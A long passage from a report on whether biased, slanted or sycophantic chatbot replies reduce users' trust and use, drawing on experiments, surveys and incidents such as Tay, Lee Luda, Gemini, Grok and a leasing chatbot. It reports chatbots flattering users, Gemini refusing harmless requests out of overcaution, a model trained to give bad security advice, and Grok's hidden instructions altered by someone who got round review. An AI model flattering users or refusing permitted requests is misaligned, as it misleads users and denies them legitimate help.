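Some increase in trust is reasonable among people who found no biased replies, but their test was weak. Suppose a chatbot gives a biased reply to one in 100 of the questions people think of asking. Someone who asks ten questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no biased reply (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so seeing none does little to distinguish this chatbot from one with no bias.

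The increase is harder to justify for people who did find a problem. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that users treat replies as deliberate and reasoned, although the model produces them partly by chance. They also think that users judge trustworthiness by how well the chatbot performs and how useful it is. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* adds that a professional tone, quick answers and the mere presence of citations raised trust. Gulati and Oliver had named much the same qualities without data of their own.

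According to the university, participants tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A user might check that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb but overlook the kind of implicit social biases that worried Zhou and colleagues.

People who trusted the chatbot more at the start also flagged fewer problems. They may have looked less carefully or judged the same replies more leniently. Either way, the users who start with the most trust are the least likely to find problems that would reduce it.

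Comparing ratings from before and after the task can't show whether the search raised trust, because an hour of ordinary help might also have raised it. A few people's trust may also have collapsed after one very bad reply, which the average wouldn't show. But given the result, it seems unlikely that users who casually test a chatbot will usually end up warier of it.

### A warning that the chatbot is on the other side

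People who never find bias themselves may still hear about it from a politician or a newspaper. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such claims affect a conversation. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

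The researchers varied only what participants read beforehand. One group read nothing about bias. A second read a general caution that no system is perfectly neutral. The other two groups read that models like ChatGPT had learned from material that favoured the opposing party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a right-wing one. To strengthen the warning, the researchers also showed one of these two groups facts about the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

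Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4. It fell by 1.20 points on average in the group that read nothing and by 0.86 points after the strong warning:

loss of persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

The milder party warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general caution had no measurable effect. The strong warning also cut the share of people who gave up their belief entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%. Because the chatbot argued for the expert view, suspicion of bias left more people with a mistaken belief. Perceived bias can also harm users, by leading them to dismiss helpful information.

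The strong warning also slightly reduced participants' willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 SD) and their trust in chatbots to give reliable information (by 0.10 SD).

Everyone used the same model with the same instructions, so the warning alone caused these losses. The chatbot's replies differed in wording because people who had read the strong warning wrote and argued more, but that difference also resulted from the warning.

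The warnings also had an effect when they were probably wrong about the direction of the bias. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right, although audits had mostly found mainstream chatbots to the left of centre. The warnings still made Democrats more likely to see a bias against their party, and the drop in ChatGPT's persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the parties. A company can therefore lose goodwill over a bias its chatbot doesn't have. Removing a real bias may also do little to improve its reputation if critics keep repeating the accusation.

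The question about future use covered only opinions on politics and economics, and someone who no longer wants to debate tariffs with ChatGPT may still ask it for recipes. The trust question covered chatbots in general, but the answers are poor evidence that distrust spreads from one chatbot to others, because the warning itself was about "large language models like ChatGPT". Participants also answered the trust question just after classifying ChatGPT's political bias, which would have reminded them of the warning. Nobody checked whether any effects lasted beyond the survey.

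The fall in persuasion seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that people who noticed a slant changed their views as much as those who did not. The experiments' designs may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned some people to get a warning before the conversation, so they could argue back from the first reply. Fisher and colleagues' participants had to notice the slant unaided, perhaps only after they had accepted much of what the chatbot wrote.

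### Whose side the chatbot takes

The general caution in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no effect, perhaps because it did not name a side. People may care more about bias against them than about bias in general.

The largest study of how users perceive political slant offers some support for this. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the replies. On 18 of the questions, participants perceived nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant, and that OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's Gemini models the most neutral.

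The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. Participants perceived less slant, especially Republicans, and reported more satisfaction. Republicans, whom the slant had worked against, also expressed modestly more interest in using the models in future, although interest expressed in a survey may not lead to a subscription. Participants also did not know which company's model had written the replies, whereas actual ChatGPT users know the brand and have usually seen far more of its answers about work or cooking than about politics.

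A neutral chatbot can appeal even to people who distrust mainstream sources. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* reports two studies of a chatbot that set mainstream and alternative views side by side on divisive subjects such as climate change. People with strong beliefs in conspiracy theories responded positively, as did people with weaker beliefs. In the larger study, which had only 177 participants, those who trusted the chatbot and found it useful were also the ones who intended to use it.

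In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students talk with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. They compared three versions of the chatbot: a balanced one that gave one argument for the student's view and one against it, one that always supported the student, and one that always disagreed. Students later rated their trust from 1 to 7.

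| Chatbot | Average trust | Students who changed their position |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

The opposing chatbot scored about 1.3 SD lower on trust than the balanced one and 0.8 SD lower than the agreeing one. The difference between the balanced and agreeing chatbots could be due to chance. Constant opposition thus reduced trust substantially, but constant agreement did not increase it compared with presenting both sides fairly.

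Part of the penalty comes from how Song and colleagues measured trust. Their questions included whether the advice seemed objective, with no hidden agenda, so a chatbot that visibly took sides was bound to score lower. The opposing chatbot also had to disagree with whatever the student wrote, so it switched sides when a student did, and two students complained about its inconsistency.

The least trusted chatbot changed the most minds, with a statistically significant lead over the balanced one, and students praised its reasoning. The exact percentages mean little because each group had fewer than 30 people and few people feel strongly about the subject. But the results do show that people don't necessarily ignore a chatbot they rate low on trust.

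A chatbot's slant may also interact with the slant of other sources. In *Feeds of Distrust* (2025), Govers, Pareek and colleagues had people read online news articles and then question a chatbot, with both the articles and the chatbot slanted towards a particular position. Participants were strikingly ready to adopt the biased chatbot's narrative. People who use a chatbot to check a slanted article may therefore just adopt the chatbot's slant instead, or have the article's slant confirmed.

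All these experiments concern opinions, and none tested stereotypes. If a stereotype puts off only the group it is about, the resulting loss of users would be hard to see in an overall average. Suppose a stereotype concerns a group that makes up 5% of users, reduces their willingness to continue by 0.5 SD and leaves everybody else unmoved. The average falls by only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 SD. The sample-size formula used earlier for pay advice also works for differences in SD, if the two variances are set to 1:

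n = 2.80² × (1 + 1) ÷ 0.025² ≈ 25,000

An experiment would need about 25,000 people in each of its two groups to detect that fall reliably, but about 63 in each if it recruited only members of the affected group. Experiments on general samples, including all those above, could easily miss it.

### Harmful replies that people like

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, is the clearest case of a harmful fault that works in the user's favour. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might assure someone that they were right to leave a friend out of a party. Zhou and colleagues' claim relies on the assumption that harmful replies also put people off. Sycophancy is a test of that assumption, although it is neither social bias nor political slant.

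Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's readers had condemned the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

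In their most realistic experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat some participants' actions as reasonable and justified, and the others' as unreasonable and unjustified. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

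In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the flattering version of the chatbot 8% higher for competence and reliability and 9% higher for integrity than the other version. Their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. Participants described both versions as objective or fair about equally often, so many evidently did not notice that the flattering one sided with them regardless of what they had done.

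The biased replies here did harm and also made the chatbot more attractive, and most users probably did not recognise the bias. As in the hiring experiment, some of the harm falls on people who have no say in whether the chatbot stays in use, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

These figures may overstate the appeal of flattery, because Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to disapprove and had no neutral version. Some of the 13% may reflect dislike of being scolded. Song and colleagues did include a balanced chatbot, and participants trusted it slightly more than the agreeing one. A developer might lose little by replacing flattery with a fair account of both sides, although a result from discussions of economic growth may not apply to moral judgements of a user's own behaviour, which are more personal.

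Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy if users prefer it, and that training models on users' ratings can increase it. Very obvious flattery can still backfire, as OpenAI found when it withdrew a sycophantic update in 2025. Users could also give good ratings to stereotypes that confirm what they already believe, but these experiments did not test that.

### Telling people that a chatbot flatters them

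If flattery works because people mistake it for an objective opinion, telling them about it should weaken its effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. A banner stayed on the screen for everyone except a comparison group, which saw none. A banner disclosing only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The table gives the effects of two more specific banners, in standard deviations (SD).

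| Outcome | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | The same, plus a warning about harm to relationships and well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief of having been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

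People trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again, similar to the effect of DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a chatbot but do not reduce its influence on them.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The effect on people's belief that they were right, −0.08 or −0.09 SD, is close to the −0.11 SD for several of the significant results. Its confidence interval for either banner extends to about −0.20 SD, so labels could still reduce this belief by a useful amount. There is stronger evidence that labels don't change people's intention to make amends, at least for the longer banner.

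The difference from the party warning, which clearly reduced persuasion, may still be real. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the banners did not affect how understood and validated people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. Another explanation, which would fit both experiments, is that warnings may work best when people welcome the message. People who distrusted ChatGPT's politics gained a reason to keep a belief they already held, whereas people who took the flattery banner seriously would have had to admit that they might be in the wrong.

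All these effects on trust and future use are small compared with the effect of learning for certain that an answer is wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested indicators of how reliable a chatbot's answers were, on subjects including gardening and medicine. Participants later learned whether each answer was correct. Their average willingness to recommend the chatbot was 3.32 after a correct answer and 1.6 after an incorrect one, a difference of roughly 1.5 SD. The type of indicator made no difference.

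This comparison is rough because a general warning is very different from a proven error, but it suggests that people judge a chatbot mainly by whether it gives them good answers. Biased service could therefore drive many people away, but only if someone revealed the bias to them, as the researchers revealed the errors here.

### Following advice despite doubts

People may act on a chatbot's answer even when they suspect it is wrong, as did the participant quoted in the title of *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told 15 people that they were testing a new chatbot for computer security, and gave them five tasks on a simulated work laptop, such as choosing a password or setting up antivirus software. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model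 they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters.

Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most sceptical of advice to leave the laptop unencrypted or turn off its automatic screen lock, which clashed with what they knew. They generally accepted the suggestion to run several antivirus programs at once because they already believed the chatbot's justification, that one program might catch what another missed. Users may likewise accept a stereotype they already half believe.

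Lit and colleagues recorded what people did on the laptop, whereas most of the other experiments relied on answers to questions. However, participants were likely to follow the chatbot's advice because the written tasks told them to, they could not check it online, and the laptop they were making less secure was not their own. With only 15 people, the study can show that someone may rely on a chatbot while doubting it, but not how often this happens outside a laboratory.

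Song and colleagues' results with an opposing chatbot, and the recruiters who followed recommendations they rated as poor, both suggest that people may keep relying on a system they rate poorly. An office worker who learns that a chatbot is biased may give it a lower score on a questionnaire but use it again the next day, because checking everything by hand takes longer.

None of these laboratory experiments tracked whether participants returned to the chatbot afterward. The figures for future use, from 0.20 SD lower after a party warning to 13% higher after flattery, are participants' predictions of their own behavior, made within minutes of a conversation.

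## Surveys and usage figures

In experiments, people who learned of a bias were slightly less willing to keep using a chatbot. If the same happens in ordinary life, chatbot use should be lower among people who worry about bias and among groups that biased replies harm or offend. Recent surveys, most of them American, show little sign of this, but hardly any asked the same people about both bias and use.

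### Widespread worry and widespread use

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). About as many worried about job losses (56%), and more worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI (66%). Because the question was about decisions made by AI, some respondents may have been thinking of hiring programs rather than chatbot replies.

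McClain and colleagues also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, whom they found through AI conference programmes. Of these experts, 55% were highly concerned about bias, the same share as among the public. But 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. People can evidently worry about bias and still be enthusiastic about AI, and this worry can't explain why the public is so much warier than the experts.

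By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used one every day, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 adults reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share using ChatGPT was 44%, up from 34% a year earlier.

The two surveys can't show whether worried people use chatbots less, because they sampled different people. Suppose that 55% of adults were still worried in 2026. The published totals would then fit any rate of chatbot use among worried people from 7% to 89%. The rate would be 7% (4 ÷ 55) if all of the other 45% used chatbots, because only 4% of adults would be both worried and users. It would be 89% (49 ÷ 55) if all users, who make up 49% of adults, were worried.

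### Reasons for not using chatbots

Pew asked people who never use chatbots about five possible reasons for not using them. The table shows their answers (*Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
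| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The survey did not list bias as a reason for not using chatbots, so it can't show how many people avoid them because of it. Some people who think chatbots are biased probably chose the reason about accuracy, since they wouldn't expect a slanted answer to be accurate. Distrust of accuracy was a major reason for 45% of the 51% who never use chatbots, or about 23% of all adults. Concern about bias could account for much of that distrust or almost none of it.

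Removing the bias would also lead only some of the people who object to it to use chatbots. The shares of non-users citing each major reason add up to 191%, so the average non-user gave almost two. A person who dislikes bias but has no interest in chatbots would probably not use an unbiased one. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months.

### How users separate fairness, trust and risk

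In December 2024, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues surveyed 123 Americans, nearly all of them chatbot users, about bias, trust and use for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (2025). Participants rated how likely chatbots were to produce various bad replies, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and how much they agreed with statements about trust and fairness. The researchers then used factor analysis to find which questions people tended to answer alike.

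The questions about risk fell into three clusters. Participants rated offensive language as the least likely (1.69 on average), discrimination, such as replies that reinforce harmful stereotypes, as more likely (2.16), and unhelpful or false replies as the most likely (2.86). The last cluster included questions about whether chatbots are less helpful in certain languages or dialects and whether they are less helpful for different social groups. Users therefore seem to regard worse service as a problem of quality more than of prejudice. In Pew's survey, people with this view might well have given distrust of accuracy as their reason.

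Trust also depended more on expected errors than on expected stereotypes. Trust in a chatbot's reliability had a correlation of −0.63 with expecting unhelpful or false replies and −0.44 with expecting discrimination. But people who expected one also tended to expect the other (0.69), so the second figure may only reflect the first. A partial correlation estimates what is left of the link between trust and expected discrimination among people who expect equally many errors:

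partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

= (−0.44 + 0.63 × 0.69) / √[(1 − 0.63²)(1 − 0.69²)] ≈ −0.01

Here r₁ is the correlation between trust and expected discrimination, r₂ is the correlation between trust and expected errors, and r₃ is the correlation between the two expectations. Holding expected errors constant leaves almost no correlation between trust and expected discrimination. The same calculation for trust in a chatbot's good intentions gives −0.20, so expecting stereotypes may reduce that kind of trust a little. However, the cluster on errors includes the two questions about worse service, so holding it constant also removes some concern about bias.

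Tolsdorf and colleagues sorted participants into three types by their answers. The 37 "Hesitant Skeptics" had the least trust and rated discrimination 3.15 on average, compared with 1.43 among the 44 "Confident Adopters". Even so, 41% of the Hesitant Skeptics used chatbots more than once a week, as did 62% of the group in between and 75% of the Confident Adopters.

If the sceptics had used chatbots as often as everyone else, 69% of the sample would have been frequent users instead of 60%. Perceived bias probably accounts for less than the full nine-point difference, because the sceptics also expected more errors and because people who seldom use chatbots have had less chance to come to trust them. But a survey of users misses anyone who had already stopped using chatbots because of bias.

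### Falling trust and rising use

Larger surveys confirm that people who trust AI use it more. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey in 47 countries, found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use.

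Over time, though, trust in AI has fallen while use has grown. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed twice, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% in 2022 to 56% in 2024, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. ChatGPT appeared and spread around the world in those two years. In the United States, NORC found that between August and November 2025, the share of women who expected AI to make society worse rose from 51% to 59%, while the share who used it in their personal lives rose from 56% to 58%.

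American adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, but 48% of them expect AI to harm society and only 14% expect it to do good. Gallup also found that Americans' attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults.

Lost trust may still have reduced use despite these trends, because chatbots also improved and more employers introduced them, which could have hidden the effect. But the trends suggest that trust and use are linked in large part because people come to trust what they find useful. In the 47-country survey, more people had confidence in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethics, which included fairness (52%).

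Some people see AI as a remedy for bias. In the 47 countries, 54% of respondents had experienced or observed greater fairness from its use, for example because it reduced human bias. Someone who expects a bank clerk to be prejudiced may prefer a chatbot that is somewhat less biased.

### Women, ethnic minorities and speakers of other languages

The table shows how many people in each group ever used a chatbot in Pew's February 2026 survey.

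| Group | Share who use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 47% |
| White | 46% |
| Black | 49% |
| Hispanic | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 50% |

In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues conclude that this gap has since closed, though the change may be partly due to a new wording of the question. NORC's smaller surveys put the gap in personal use of AI at 12 points in April 2025, 7 in August and 9 in November. With roughly 550 men and 550 women in each survey, the gap's margin of error is about 6 points, so these figures fit either a slow narrowing or no change.

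If the feedback loop described by Hashimoto and colleagues affected women on a large scale, the share of women among users would fall. Neither set of surveys shows such a fall. However, women who use chatbots seem to get less out of them than men do. Only 20% of women use one daily, compared with 27% of men, and 25% of women say chatbots help their productivity, compared with 35% of men. If everyone who reported this benefit uses chatbots, that is 53% of female users and 70% of male users.

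Worse replies to women could explain this difference, but OpenAI's audit found no significant difference in quality between replies to users with male and female names. Other possible causes are different jobs and different levels of confidence, since 22% of men and 15% of women feel extremely or very confident using chatbots.

Black and Hispanic adults use chatbots at least as much as White adults, though many Americans doubt that AI serves everyone equally. In the 2024 survey, four in ten thought that AI designers consider White adults' perspectives at least somewhat well, and a quarter or fewer thought the same about the perspectives of Black, Hispanic or Asian adults. NORC found no difference in trust between ethnic groups. Between April and November 2025, personal use rose by 12 points among Hispanic adults, 13 among non-Hispanic White adults and 15 among everyone else.

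Simple comparisons of chatbot use between ethnic groups can mislead, because use also depends heavily on age and income. Use falls from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those over 64, and rises from 41% among lower-income adults to 66% among upper-income adults. A group with many young members could therefore use chatbots more than average even if biased replies put some of them off. When Gottfried and colleagues controlled for gender, age, income and education, Asian adults still used chatbots more than other groups.

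In the survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, people who were not heterosexual made up 35% of the sceptics (13 of 37), compared with about 16% of the other participants. Non-White participants tended towards the confident group, so belonging to a minority doesn't by itself predict distrust.

Much less is known about languages and dialects. Pew's figure for Asian adults leaves out people who don't speak English, whom poor service in another language would affect most. Comparisons between countries help a little. Chatbots learn largely from English text, yet 83% of Egyptians believed that AI systems were accurate and helpful, compared with half of Finns. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that AI fills gaps where resources are scarce. Someone who lives far from a doctor may still welcome a mediocre answer in Arabic about a medical problem.

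### Supporters of each party

Republicans use chatbots as much as Democrats do and are more favourable to AI in general, even though people in both parties perceive most chatbots as leaning left, which gives Republicans more reason to object to political slant. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

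Distrust may instead limit what people use chatbots for. In the same September survey, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Republicans had the lowest share, which suggests that fear of a left-wing slant was not the main cause.

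Groups that chatbots stereotype also plan to use them for political information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, reports that 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots, based on a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people by the polling firm Change Research. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so.

### Workplaces

At work, someone else often decides whether a chatbot is available. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees. The table covers those whose organisation provides AI tools but who rarely or never use AI.

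| Reason | Never use AI | Use AI infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Bias would most naturally fall under ethical opposition, which is as common among non-users as concern about privacy. The two groups differ by 18 points on ethical opposition but only 5 on privacy, so ethics could matter a good deal for whether people start to use AI. But employees may oppose AI because it threatens jobs or uses a lot of electricity, and Kemp gives no separate figure for bias.

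Among employees who strongly agreed that their manager supports the use of AI, 78% used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of other employees. An employee who dislikes a chatbot's stereotypes may still use it if their manager expects them to.

Employees' answers can't explain why some organisations don't buy a chatbot, so they can't show whether companies hold back because they anticipate bias. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at one point reports this as 49% of organisations, but large employers count for more in a survey of employees. If one company with 900 employees adopts AI and ten companies with 10 employees each do not, 90% of employees work for a company that has adopted AI, but 9% of the companies have adopted it.

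Gallup found that 29% of employees in finance used AI daily, more than in any other industry except technology, at 44%. Banks have to obey laws against discrimination in lending, so if legal fears held organisations back, finance should be among the more cautious industries. This is only a rough test, because an employee who uses a chatbot to draft a memo creates much less legal risk than a bank that lets one advise customers about loans.

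According to Brookings, the Trump administration sought to restrict federal purchases to AI models that are truth-seeking and show "ideological neutrality" through an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order defines ideological bias broadly, including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer could therefore lose government sales because of its efforts to reduce social bias. However, the order affects which chatbots officials may buy and does not necessarily reduce how many they use.

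### What rising totals cannot show

Biased replies have not stopped chatbots from spreading. OpenAI has a billion users, and in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. But chatbots might have spread even faster without bias, and usage totals can't be used to tell whether they would have.

Suppose bias keeps away one in 20 of the American adults who would otherwise use ChatGPT. Without that bias, the share using it in 2026 would have been 46.3% (44 ÷ 0.95) instead of 44%, and the share a year earlier 35.8% instead of 34%. Use grows by about 10 points either way, so the trend would not reveal the loss, which would amount to about six million adults by 2026. A company could detect it by giving some randomly chosen users a less biased version and comparing how many in each group still use the chatbot months later.

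A loss of users would not show that biased replies drove them away unless the cause was known. In 2026 campaigners urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because of OpenAI's politics. Anyone who cancelled for that reason was reacting to the company's conduct, and would have had the same reason to cancel even if every reply had been fair. Someone who cancels may also keep using the free version or pay for a competitor, so a fall in subscriptions alone would not show that fewer people use chatbots.

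People who object to biased replies may keep using a chatbot because they have no better alternative. Those who object to political slant have some choice. Brookings mentions Gab AI and Truth Search, which conservative social media companies built to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots, and Grok is widely available. But no more than about one in ten American adults use Grok, so most Republicans who use chatbots evidently rely on others. People who object to stereotypes may have no real alternative, since all 23 models in the StereoTales study produced harmful associations. They would have to give up chatbots altogether to avoid them, even if they rely on one for work.

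## Incidents in which biased replies became public

Usage totals can't isolate the effect of bias, but public incidents have dates, so we can track what happened to a chatbot afterwards. In the best-known cases, users found offensive replies within hours or weeks of a launch or update, and the company quickly switched off part or all of the system. Two less famous cases concern tenants who pay part of their rent with a housing voucher, a US government subsidy for people on low incomes. The replies in those cases contained no slurs, and the fault lasted much longer.

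### Offensive replies that spread within days

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016. The chatbot imitated the way young people write and learned from its conversations, and by the next day users had taught it to post racist and homophobic messages, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016). Microsoft shut Tay down, apologised, and promised to bring it back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. On 30 March, however, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, some of the new posts were about drugs, and Microsoft shut Tay down again.

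Tay was online too briefly to show whether people would have stopped using it. The chatbot Lee Luda had a much larger audience. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 as a 20-year-old student character, after training it on couples' messages from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reported that it wrote in one conversation that it "despised" gay people, and in another that it would "rather die" than live with a disability. Nobody knows how many of its more than 600,000 teenage users received such replies.

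After many complaints, Scatter Lab announced on 11 January 2021, 19 days after the launch, that it was suspending the service (DW, *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*). Use then fell to zero because the company switched Luda off, so the case fits Zhou and colleagues' claim, which is about deployment, better than it fits the idea that disappointed users stop using a chatbot. People objected to the replies, but also to Scatter Lab's training of Luda on private messages. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, South Koreans also argued over whether to blame the company for weak filters or the users who had provoked the chatbot. Scatter Lab promised to bring Luda back after an upgrade, and relaunched it in 2022.

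In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave users historically inaccurate pictures that often played down or left out White people, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported. To avoid bias, Google had tuned Gemini's feature for generating images of people so that a request for a football player, for example, would produce people of various ethnicities. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that this tuning did not account for requests where variety was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

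Users noticed problems with Gemini's pictures of people soon after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), but the pictures only went viral in the third week. On 22 February 2024, Google paused all images of people and left the rest of Gemini running. It restored the feature later that year. Users who were refused a picture of a White person received worse service because of the group they asked about, even though Google had meant to serve everyone well. Correcting one bias can thus cause another, and a developer's own tests may miss the new bias because they were designed to detect the old one.

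xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, had two scandals in 2025. At about 3:15 in the morning of 14 May, somebody changed the hidden instruction that Grok receives with each question. For a few hours it then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and went on to write about attacks on white farmers, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Its process for reviewing such changes existed, but someone had got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

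In the second, worse scandal, xAI published a new instruction over the weekend of 4 July telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that outdated code in an update, not the underlying model, had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) says that both Grok's instructions and the material it draws on probably played a role. These explanations are compatible, because such an instruction could make a model more likely to copy extremist posts.

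The closest bias case from 2026 is Google's AI summary about being alone with an Algerian. A comedian exposed it in August, and it was gone within days. No launch or faulty update marks when such answers began, so Google may have been giving them for a long time before anyone compared its answers about an Algerian and an Italian.

### A refusal that one renter reported

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman, wanted to use a housing voucher to rent a flat in Wheeling, a suburb of Chicago. The leasing chatbot on the website of the management company, Harbor Group, replied that it would not accept vouchers. She complained to a local fair-housing group, Open Communities (2024), which investigated the chatbot's statements about vouchers at about 100 Harbor Group properties. Open Communities found the same blanket refusal in several states. On 25 September 2023, it sued Harbor Group and PERQ, the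 firm that supplied the chatbot.

The chatbot's refusal of voucher holders did not mention race. Open Communities argued in *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) that it was still discriminatory, because 85% of voucher holders in the Chicago area are Black. American fair-housing law forbids policies that have an unjustified discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and Illinois law separately protects tenants from discrimination over their source of income.

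The parties settled in January 2024, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, Harbor Group agreed not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income and to report its decisions on them in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply any client with a chatbot that automatically and unlawfully rejects voucher holders. Both companies were also to work with Open Communities on new answers for the chatbot. The chatbot therefore stayed in use, and only what it wrote about vouchers had to change.

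Richardson did not get the flat, and the complaint described her as feeling "discouraged" and "devalued", according to The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024). The chatbot may have turned away many voucher holders, since Harbor Group says it owns and manages 55,000 flats, but nobody has published the number.

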